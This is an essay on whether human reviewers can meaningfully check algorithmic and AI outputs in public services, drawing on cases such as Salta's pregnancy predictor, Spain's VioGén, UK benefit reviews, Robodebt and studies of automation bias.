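In April 2018 Juan Manuel Urtubey, then governor of the Argentine province of Salta, claimed on television that a system the province had developed with Microsoft could identify, by name and address, a girl who was 86% "predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy five or six years later. WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That 'Predicted' Teen Pregnancy* (Jemio, Hagerty and Aranda, 2022) reports that the data covered about 12,700 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The records included their age, ethnicity and disabilities, and whether their home had hot water in the bathroom.

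*Sobre la predicción automática de embarazos adolescentes* (2018), by the Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, identifies three faults in the published method. First, the developers tested the model on records nearly identical to some of those it had learned from, which inflated the accuracy figure. Second, the data were probably biased, because pregnancy is a sensitive subject that families may conceal from a surveyor. Third, and most seriously, the survey recorded a girl's circumstances at the same time as whether she was or had been pregnant, so the model could at best identify girls who resembled those already pregnant. Forecasting a pregnancy five years ahead would have required following girls for five years.

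So the data lacked the decisive information. Whether a ten-year-old girl becomes pregnant at sixteen depends on things like access to contraception and whether someone abuses her, and a question about hot water mostly measures poverty. A social worker reviewing the list would also have had no way to tell a right forecast from a wrong one (see the next section).

The case for using the system was also weak on reversibility, urgency and consent. A contraception leaflet sent to the wrong girl does no lasting harm, but officials can't easily forget that the government once listed her as a future teenage mother. Nothing was urgent enough to justify a shortcut, since the forecast supposedly reached years ahead. Consent was doubtful because a household that answers a survey about its living conditions has not agreed to a pregnancy forecast for its daughter, and a ten-year-old could hardly agree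 to one herself.

Preventing unwanted pregnancies is a lawful purpose, but Argentina's data protection law treats information about health and sexual life as sensitive and restricts its collection largely to purposes of general interest that a law authorises. The province would have needed to explain why prevention required a list of names. Directing help to those who needed it most when money was short is a reasonable aim, but the province could have offered sex education and contraception to every teenager in the poorest neighbourhoods. That wouldn't have required predictions about individuals, because the offer does no harm if it reaches a teenager who doesn't need it.

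### Five places for the reviewer

If the system passes these questions, the deployer must decide when a person examines the case. *Rethinking the Loop* distinguishes between people who keep or change a finished output, people who use the output as a tool in their own decision, and people who only supply input while the system decides. The Arkansas nurse had the last of these roles. The table divides the remaining possibilities further.

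| Where the reviewer stands | What the reviewer can catch | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Decides first, then gets the output as a second opinion | Outputs that conflict with the reviewer's own judgement; sometimes the reviewer's own slips | Mistakes that the reviewer and the system share |
| Approves or changes every output | Any error that the file reveals, in either direction | Errors that a hurried or trusting reviewer accepts |
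| Reviews only adverse outputs | Wrongful refusals, cuts and accusations | People whom the system wrongly cleared or rated as safe |
| Reviews only uncertain cases | Errors in cases that the system scores as borderline | Errors that come with a confident score |
| Reviews on complaint | Errors that the affected person notices and contests | Errors that nobody contests, and harm done in the meantime |

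Deciding first gives the most protection against automation bias, because the reviewer forms a view before seeing the system's output. But it takes as much staff time as having no system, so an organisation that bought the software to save money will be reluctant to use it this way. It suits rare, serious decisions, such as detaining a psychiatric patient.

Reviewing only adverse outputs, as California requires of its insurers, takes much less work, and it works when a mistaken favourable decision does little damage. But the deployer has to be careful about what counts as adverse, because when a woman has reported her partner, a low risk score is the output that is adverse to her.

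Reviewing decisions only when someone complains costs the least. This is tolerable for small sums that the office can repay, but someone with advanced dementia is unlikely to appeal, and in Arkansas few of the people who did appeal won. The last three positions also have a legal drawback in Britain and the EU, where decisions that nobody examined still count as automated.

### VioGén and the women it rated as low risk

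Police in most of Spain are in the second position. They use VioGén, a system the Interior Ministry launched in 2007, to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. After a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire, which from 2019 had 35 indicators, including the violence so far, the man's behaviour and history, and the woman's vulnerability. The software gave each answer a preset weight and added up the weights, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. The total placed the woman at one of five risk levels: unappreciated (no appreciable risk), low, medium, high or extreme. A separate scale, added in 2019, looked for signs that the man might kill her and could raise the level.

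Officers can raise the level but not lower it. This is sensible because setting the level too low is the more dangerous mistake, and it also protects women from an officer who doesn't believe them. However, officers accept the software's level in about 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't prove automation bias, but it means the officers' judgement seldom changes the result except through how they answer the questions.

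*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, New York Times, 2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband to the police near Madrid in 2022. VioGén rated her as low risk. She went home, and he stabbed her to death seven weeks later. Current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, and a judicial review of 98 such killings found that 55 of the victims had been rated negligible or low risk.

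The 55 deaths are weaker evidence against the formula than they look. Most women in VioGén have a low rating, so many of those killed would come from that group even if each woman in it faced much less danger than a woman rated high. Killings are also rare compared with reports, and no questionnaire can predict them well. The deaths are more useful as evidence of where to put human attention. The risk level determines how much protection a woman gets and how soon the police reassess her. They do so within 72 hours at the extreme level, but can take up to 60 days at the low one. A rating that is wrongly low therefore also delays the next point at which an officer might notice the mistake. The seven weeks in Hemid's case fell within the 60-day limit.

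In January 2025 the Interior Ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2 and abolished the "unappreciated" risk level, so every woman who reports now gets at least a low rating and the follow-up that comes with it. This makes the most dangerous kind of mistake less harmful even if nobody notices it. It doesn't help officers work out which of the many women rated low need more protection. To help with that, the police could have a specialist examine a random sample of low ratings in depth.

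Even this would miss the women who never go to the police, because the system produces no output about them to review. According to Spain's official statistics, roughly three in four of the women killed by a partner or former partner had made no complaint against him.

### Picking claims for review in the UK

In VioGén an officer sees every woman who makes a report, whereas fraud control staff usually see only the people a system has picked out. By November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the department says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

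A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups such as ethnic minorities or disabled people. The department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The reply is consistent with the test because Targeted Case Reviews formally check whether a claim is accurate. But a claimant under review still has to produce evidence and may end up in debt.

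Before the new model, DWP already had a unit that used automation and data matching to choose claims for these reviews, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. The guide also notes that the reviews use sensitive data, which can include health data. By March 2025, around 6,000 staff were carrying out the reviews and had completed 1.15 million of them, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Its 2025 report *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% DWP had expected, so four in five reviews were of correct claims.

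The best argument for a model is that if it picks claims more accurately, DWP can find the same number of errors while reviewing fewer people's claims. The argument against is that the unnecessary reviews may fall mostly on particular groups, and that being selected for review can harm claimants even when the human reviewer then decides correctly.

Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim DWP kept reviewing. She attempted to take her own life during the first review, which began in August 2024, and her doctor told the department that she was a suicide risk. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it started the next one within three, apologised, and restarted it in March 2026. It launched another in November, again too soon, and told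 her later that month that there would be no more. Her account shows that being selected for review can itself have serious effects, which was also the Dutch regulator's concern about tax flags, though nothing in it shows that a model selected her.

Evidence about how claimants experience these reviews is still limited. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the scheme and is based on interviews with 22 claimants.

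### Finding the people whom nobody flagged

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can clear people who were wrongly flagged, but can't find anyone the system missed. The office also can't judge the system from flagged cases alone. If a third of flagged claims turn out to be wrong, the system does much better than random selection if one in 20 of all claims is wrong, but no better if a third of all claims are.

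DWP has handled this better with an older model, which flags requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff receive high-risk requests mixed with requests from a control group. DWP doesn't show them a risk rating or tell them that a model made the referral. Foxglove, a legal campaign group that had set out to challenge the algorithm, describes a similar arrangement in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* and concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review.

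The mixture guards against routine suspicion, as the Dutch guidance suggests, and also lets DWP compare the model with random selection. The department found that the model was about three times as good at identifying risky requests. The financial gain was modest. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP put the direct savings over three years at less than £5 million, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected.

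The comparison also showed that the model flagged some older age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, although staff were less likely to find fraud in their requests. It flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals too, and staff rejected the two groups' flagged requests at about the same rate. DWP judged the risk of unfair treatment minimal and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it. DWP could measure only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people flagged had answered the optional equality questions. A flag counted as correct if the caseworker rejected the request, so any bias that staff shared with the model would have made the model look more accurate.

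A control group for a fraud model won't reveal people who are paid too little, because the staff who check it are looking for fraud. To find them, DWP has specially trained staff, independent of the original decision, review random samples of ordinary cases. These staff check, among other things, whether the person could have received more, as DWP's *Background information and methodology note* explains. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, such as not reporting that a condition had worsened. Around one in ten people on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, received less than they were eligible for, as did around one in five on Disability Living Allowance, the older benefit it largely replaced.

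A sample gives DWP a reason to send a different set of cases to reviewers, such as those of people whose medical records suggest they have become more disabled since they last reported a change. But DWP can't use the sample to identify which people outside it are missing out.

### When the system chooses which outputs to send

Many offices now plan to use language models to sort or summarise text, and to send a person only the outputs that the model is unsure about. Yorke (2026) tested this kind of rule in *Beyond accuracy* by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups. The set-ups differed in seemingly harmless ways, such as whether the prompt included examples or asked the model to reason first. Yorke then applied the same rule to every set-up, flagging an output for human review if the model's probability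 score was below 0.99.

The set-ups agreed with human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions, but the share of outputs that the rule flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Under the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human coding, a better rate than for the outputs overall. By these figures, about a third of the mismatches would still never have reached a reviewer. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged roughly 11 of 1,200 outputs, though about 380 differed from the human coding. An office using that set-up would have almost nothing to review and might conclude that the system rarely needed checking.

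Part of this happened because the procedure took the score from one point in the model's text, which could fall before the final answer when reasoning came first. In those cases, the score may not have measured confidence in the answer at all. A deployer could make the same mistake without noticing, because the rule would still appear to work.

Another option is to send a reviewer the cases on which several set-ups disagree, but this misses any errors that all of them make. All eight set-ups gave the same label to 191 questions that the human coders had labelled differently, just over half of the standard set-up's mismatches. Some of these may be the coders' mistakes or matters of opinion. One question, about a struggling refuge for women fleeing violent partners, could reasonably count as either crime or social welfare.

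Yorke's experiment used parliamentary questions and a single model, and no reviewers took part, so its percentages won't apply to a benefits office. But any office that uses a score to choose which outputs its staff see can run an equivalent test on its own cases by sending reviewers a random sample of the outputs that the rule did not flag. It should repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes, because in the experiment changing the prompt alone nearly emptied the review queue.

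## Testing whether a reviewer can check the output

A random sample helps only if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one. An output is checkable if the reviewer can test it, in the time available, against evidence that doesn't come from the system. In social services, this depends mostly on whether the output is a data match or applied rule, a summary, a prediction or an allocation score.

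### Four kinds of output

A data match or an applied rule is the easiest output to check, because a document usually shows whether it is correct. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for overpaid benefits by taking people's yearly income from tax records, spreading it evenly over 26 fortnights and comparing the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The software would have counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. A reviewer with the payslips could have found the mistake in minutes, but the agency mostly left it to recipients to produce them, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier. Comparing the yearly total with the tax records would not have revealed the mistake, because the total was correct.

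Language models can now do some of this checking. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated a model's checks of about 7,000 fields in 200 applications. It counted 76% of the checks as needing no human, because they were either right or obviously wrong, such as when a digit was misplaced. But a reviewer doesn't know in advance which checks are in the other 24%, and if the model misses an error, its report looks the same as if there were none.

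In principle, a reviewer can also check an AI summary of a social worker's visit, since a recording or transcript shows what people said. But reading the whole transcript to check a one-page summary takes the time that the summary was supposed to save.

A reviewer cannot check a prediction of future harm against the outcome, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives families reported to its child-abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child will be placed in care within two years. The call screener can check whether the records behind the score are accurate and relevant to the report, but cannot check the prediction itself. Even two years later, the outcome is weak evidence of whether a single score was right, because a child with a 30% chance of placement will probably stay at home. Placement is also an imperfect measure of harm because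 it is an action the agency takes.

An allocation score includes a choice about who should get what, even though it looks like a measurement. In Arkansas, a nurse could check how much help Ethel Jacobs needed with eating, but nothing in her file could show whether people in her group should get 35 or 46 hours of care a week. That depends on how much the state is willing to spend and whose needs it puts first. A reviewer can correct the facts that go into such a score, but the table of hours is a policy, and the people responsible for it should defend it in public before the tool goes into use.

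### Bainbridge's impossible task

Even a skilled reviewer with a complete file may be unable to supervise a system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about operators who watch automatic controllers in industrial plants. A company installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working properly. The controller takes more variables into account and works faster, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator should overrule the controller when they disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

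This fits the Allegheny score well. A screener can't combine hundreds of data points in their head. If the county adopted the score because screeners predicted badly, a screener's feeling that a score of 17 is too high is a weak reason to change it.

It fits many other systems badly. Benefits decisions rarely have to happen in real time, and Brant Fries found the mistake in Jacobs's classification by working through her assessment during a trial. Offices often buy software because it is cheaper or more consistent than staff, which doesn't imply that staff can't recognise a mistake. The reviewer may also have information that the system lacks, like the nurse who had seen the person's bathroom.

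Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. If a program draws a path to the exit, a person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall, even if finding a path would have taken them a long time.

Their arithmetic shows that even a poor system can help if a person can check its answers. Suppose the system is right only 10% of the time, while a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can recognise every correct answer from the system and solves the remaining 90% of cases alone, the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. A person who cannot check the answers would do better to ignore the system.

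Bainbridge's remedy was to make the computer decide by methods and criteria, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. A public body can apply this by choosing a simple points system over a slightly more accurate model. Simplicity alone isn't enough, as the Arkansas flowchart showed.

### Whether explanations help

Many people hope that reviewers can check a system's output if it comes with an explanation. The EDPS, for example, recommends that systems provide a clear rationale for each decision so that operators can evaluate the logic.

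Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested explanations on 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose antidepressants in 17 scenarios with invented patients. Five scenarios came without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. In fact the researchers had set the recommendations themselves and made one in three of them wrong. They also varied the explanation:

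- no explanation;
- an empty one, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes;
- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction;
- prescribing rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

Five experts had rated the available drugs for each patient as 0 (a poor choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. With advice they scored 0.356, although they would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation. Correct recommendations raised their score to 0.384, a difference that could be due to chance, while wrong ones lowered it to 0.299.

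The explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from wrong recommendations. Clinicians scored lowest, 0.262, when a wrong recommendation was explained with features of the patient's history. They scored 0.327 when it was explained with rules of thumb, but the study was not precise enough to show that this kind of explanation was better than the others.

One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure, a condition that makes the drug less suitable. The patient's description mentioned the heart disease, so the clinicians had the evidence they needed to reject the recommendation.

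The study used invented patients and relied on experts' opinions to judge whether a drug would have worked. Each recommendation also carried the name of a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model. In a clinic they might learn that over months, if they ever found out which recommendations had been wrong.

Fok and Weld theorize that such explanations disappoint because a list of important features describes how the system reached its answer, whereas the reviewer needs to know whether the answer is right. Explanations can be plausible for bad recommendations and silly for good ones. They therefore expect an explanation to help only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify.

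To support this, they list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies and ask whether the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 24 of the tasks, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. The team failed to do better in 21 of those. It did better in the other three, but people did as well when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. In all five tasks where the explanation did let people verify the answer, the team beat both the person and the system.

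Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with a definite answer, and none was a decision about a person's care or liberty.

They also point out that verification can work in only one direction. A path that runs through a wall is wrong, but it doesn't show that the maze has no exit. They predict that a path to one of three exits won't help people much in judging which is nearest, because people need to see all three. Similarly, when a housing office ranks homeless families, an explanation of one family's score can't show that this family should come before the next one unless the reviewer can compare them.

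Explanations of the system's reasoning can still reveal a glaring fault, such as a lung-cancer detector that bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. They are probably more useful to people who test the model than to someone deciding a single case.

### An assistant that cites the file

A 2026 experiment in debt collection comes closer to what a benefits office does. When someone being sued doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which usually means the plaintiff wins. In Los Angeles County, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, so if court staff miss a mistake, probably nobody else will notice it. Staff spend about four minutes on each case, and the average file has about 55 pages.

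In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a company that buys debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

They then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement separately, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. The assistant retrieves the relevant pages, and a language model extracts quotations and tables from them. Software searches for each extract in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation based on the remaining extracts, and the reviewer can open the cited page.

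To test it, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. For the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time (about 13 seconds).

The gains were largest where the students had to search many pages for a single fact. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment, and from 86% to 95% on the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt. Accuracy barely changed on whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, which takes little searching.

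This fits Fok and Weld's theory but doesn't prove it. The study compared working with the assistant to working without it, so its results can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, so students could have improved just by agreeing with it. They caught most of its mistakes, so they weren't only agreeing, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

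The sample also included few defects of each kind. Six cases lacked documentation of who had owned the debt, and each group caught half of them. Court staff have more experience than the students but less than half as much time, so the effect in a real court could be larger or smaller.

A reviewer can look up whether a payment happened within four years. The antidepressant study involved predicting whether a drug would work for a patient, and no citation can confirm such a prediction in advance.

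### Summaries and draft case notes

A summary contains many small claims and leaves things out. The UK Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. In the pilots, staff with a summary took an average of 23 minutes, or 32%, less to review a transcript, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A check of a sample of decisions found no effect on quality.

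However, technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The staff never saw those summaries, so the pilots can't show whether they would have noticed the problems. The 23 minutes also leave out the specialists' time. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, and some users reported that they saved little time as a result.

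By April 2026 the tool was in early use. A minister told Parliament that it is only an aid and that staff can't use it to decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). A legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration-law information service, objects that the tool creates new text instead of indexing what the applicant said. This matters for checking because a reviewer can read a summary instead of the transcript, whereas an index would direct them to the transcript itself.

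In social care, checking habits vary widely. Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, described 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who use AI to turn recorded conversations into case notes. He was speaking in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar by CELCIS, a Scottish organisation that works on children's care. Some social workers checked every line and saved no time. Others read the note for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. One found that the tool had added symptoms of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned. None of the social workers believed that errors remained in their own notes, but some had noticed possible errors in their colleagues' notes.

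At the same event, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, gave a much more favourable account. He said staff in a pilot there saved up to nine hours a week, felt less stressed and paid more attention to the people in front of them. They must edit every note before it enters the record. Both accounts can be true, since the time saved depends on how closely staff check the notes. Neither included a count of the errors that staff missed.

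Some errors are almost impossible to spot in a single summary. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in AI descriptions of men than of women, and the summaries were more likely to omit or soften women's needs when those needs were similar to men's. A social worker who reads one woman's softened summary has nothing to compare it with. A council can find the pattern by giving the model the same notes twice, changing only the person's gender.

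Long cases are a further problem because a model can make mistakes in the files that take a reviewer longest to read. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) compared a model's labels with people's labels for which child-welfare notes related to the activities planned for a family. The model tended to label ordinary notes as related. If the plan mentioned a safety plan for a child's return home, for instance, the model counted any passage about safety. In very long cases, where new concerns had taken over from the original plan, its labels didn't reflect the change.

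Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. The best measurements come from medicine, where AI "scribes" draft notes of consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors without access to the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted. When a second AI did the checking, the best set-ups in the paper still detected only between 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions.

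No one has established how common omissions are. In one audit of five scribe products, they made up 76.3% of all errors. *One note in three* (2026), a census of notes from three scribes in use, found a far smaller share, but its verification process confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as an error. In an experiment that applied different standards, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. Before a council accepts a vendor's error rate, it should ask which omissions the vendor counted.

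### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use policing to argue that human review of text from a general-purpose language model is incoherent. When an officer reviews the output of a narrow tool, such as one that matches faces, the officer adds knowledge of the wider situation that the software doesn't have. But a language model that analyses a set of statements does the officer's own work. To find an error in the analysis, the officer has to know the right analysis already or work it out, which makes the model's version redundant. If the officer doesn't do this, the analysis goes unverified. The force therefore cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

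Bainbridge described a small version of this problem in 1983, citing an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

The best reply to Relins and Birks is that they treat checking as if it always meant redoing the work. The law students with the assistant were faster and more accurate because confirming a cited date takes less time than finding it. A social worker who was at a visit also knows much of what the note should contain, and can recognise an invented mention of suicidal thoughts without replaying the recording. Notes written without AI have gaps too, because an overworked social worker writing from memory on Friday about a Tuesday visit leaves things out. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that AI notes, used responsibly, may be as good as or better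 than those of a stretched social worker.

I find... 

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that a reviewer of AI text must first work out whether a passage reports a fact, draws an inference or gives an opinion, because each needs a different test. For example, a reviewer can't confirm an opinion in a draft note by checking the transcript. Reviewers still have to make these distinctions when the model is more accurate.

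The policing argument therefore remains strong for omissions, for judgements and for readers who weren't present, such as a manager who relies on a summary to decide whether a child is safe. A citation can show that a statement is in the file, but a reviewer has to read the file to find out what the summary left out. Deployers should subtract the time a proper check takes before claiming a time saving.

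### A procedure, worked for a child-protection score

A deployer can find out whether an output is checkable before anyone relies on it:

1. List every claim that the output makes or implies.
2. For each claim, name evidence that doesn't come from the system.
3. Have ordinary staff make the check on real cases, and time them.
4. Decide in advance what happens if the evidence is missing or doesn't exist.

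Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old boy has twice come to school hungry, and a tool like Allegheny's scores his family 17 out of 20. The times in the table are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own.

| Claim behind the score | Independent evidence | Time per case | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records belong to this family | Date of birth and address, confirmed with the school | 2 minutes | Discard the score |
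| The records are accurate | The original reports and what investigators found | 10 minutes | Disregard the score until someone has confirmed the records |
| The records bear on today's report | The teacher's account and a call to the school nurse | 8 minutes | Give the score no weight |
| The software calculated correctly | A separate calculation by analysts | None; test a sample after each update | Suspend the tool |
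| Children with this score enter care at the stated rate | Outcomes of the agency's past cases | None; test every year | Stop showing the score |
| This boy will come to harm | None, because it hasn't happened | Not possible | Assess his safety now |
| A score of 17 justifies an investigation | None, because this is a policy choice | Not possible | Senior officials set the threshold and defend it publicly |

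A screener is most likely to find something in the second row. The database may show three earlier reports, while the original papers show that all three came from one neighbour and that investigators found nothing. Rechecking the database wouldn't reveal this, because the score was based on it. A case note drafted by a language model is also poor evidence, unless somebody checked it at the time.

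The checks take 20 minutes per case. Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time each review takes and C the reviewers' available time. Checking 60 reports a day takes 20 hours, which four screeners can cover if each has five hours for it. With 80 reports, the same staff can properly check only three quarters of them. The agency then has to hire more screeners, shorten the list of claims or stop using the score for some reports.

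The screener has no evidence to consult for the last two claims in the table, so the score shouldn't be the reason to remove the boy from his home or, if it is low, to close the teacher's report. At most, the score can prompt the screener to read the earlier records sooner, not to open an investigation, since even one that finds nothing can frighten a family. If that is all the score contributes, the agency could show the screener the records without the score.

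## What studies find when people review algorithmic recommendations

A reviewer may accept a wrong output even when the evidence against it is easy to find. Studies of how judges, doctors, recruiters and child-protection staff use algorithmic advice seem to conflict, partly because they compare different things. Some compare people's accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. Others compare people who have a tool with people who don't. Few compare people who have a tool with the tool alone, although only that comparison shows whether the person improves on the tool. Agencies rarely let software make such decisions alone, so researchers usually have to estimate what it would have done.

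### The case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight of public bodies' algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green objects that they all rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, when most of the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably.

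The Dutch and British regulators, and the policies that ask for meaningful input, call for reviewers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. But Green argues that people with the power to override algorithms tend to use it badly, that explanations often make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

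Some of this evidence comes from police and courts. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain people whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case before it because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues, without relying on experiments, that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence that worried the court. Green concludes that officials who trust an algorithm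 only because staff will often override it should improve it or stop using it. Green would also require agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

The evidence about judges is hard to interpret. If a judge detains someone the tool rated as low risk, researchers can't observe what that person would have done if released, so they can't simply count the judge's mistakes. The judge may also have considered something the tool ignores. That possibility is a less convincing defence of the racial differences, because the extra information would have to count against Black defendants repeatedly.

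Experiments can avoid the first problem by using old cases with known outcomes. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Workers who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They couldn't judge how accurate they or the score had been, and the score led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

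These results are weak direct evidence about judges, who have legal training and hear from both sides. The online workers had only a short description of each defendant, so most of them could have done better by copying the score. The experiment is better evidence about reviewers who have no information of their own, including many in public services.

### Wrong advice given to doctors

Professionals follow wrong advice too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 suggestions wrong.

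| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. It made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then got fewer than half of the ratings right. Every mammogram in the study came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how well the radiologists would have done alone. Wrong suggestions should be rarer in a working clinic than the study's 12 in 40, which would mean fewer mistakes overall but might also make radiologists less vigilant about each wrong suggestion.

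Later work found a similar problem with language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with suggestions from ChatGPT that they could consult or ignore. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers left the suggestions unaltered for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. Doctors given the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given suggestions with errors. The course did not fully protect the doctors from these errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

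In the antidepressant experiment, US clinicians chose worse drugs when they received a wrong recommendation than when they received none. The other two studies did not make this comparison.

### Advice from an unfair system

Lawmakers often rely on human reviewers to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In early 2023, they had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which players could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict people's performance from details such as age, education and income. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left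 out both.

That summer, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two of these applicants. Some received advice from a generic model, some from a fair model, and some received none. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

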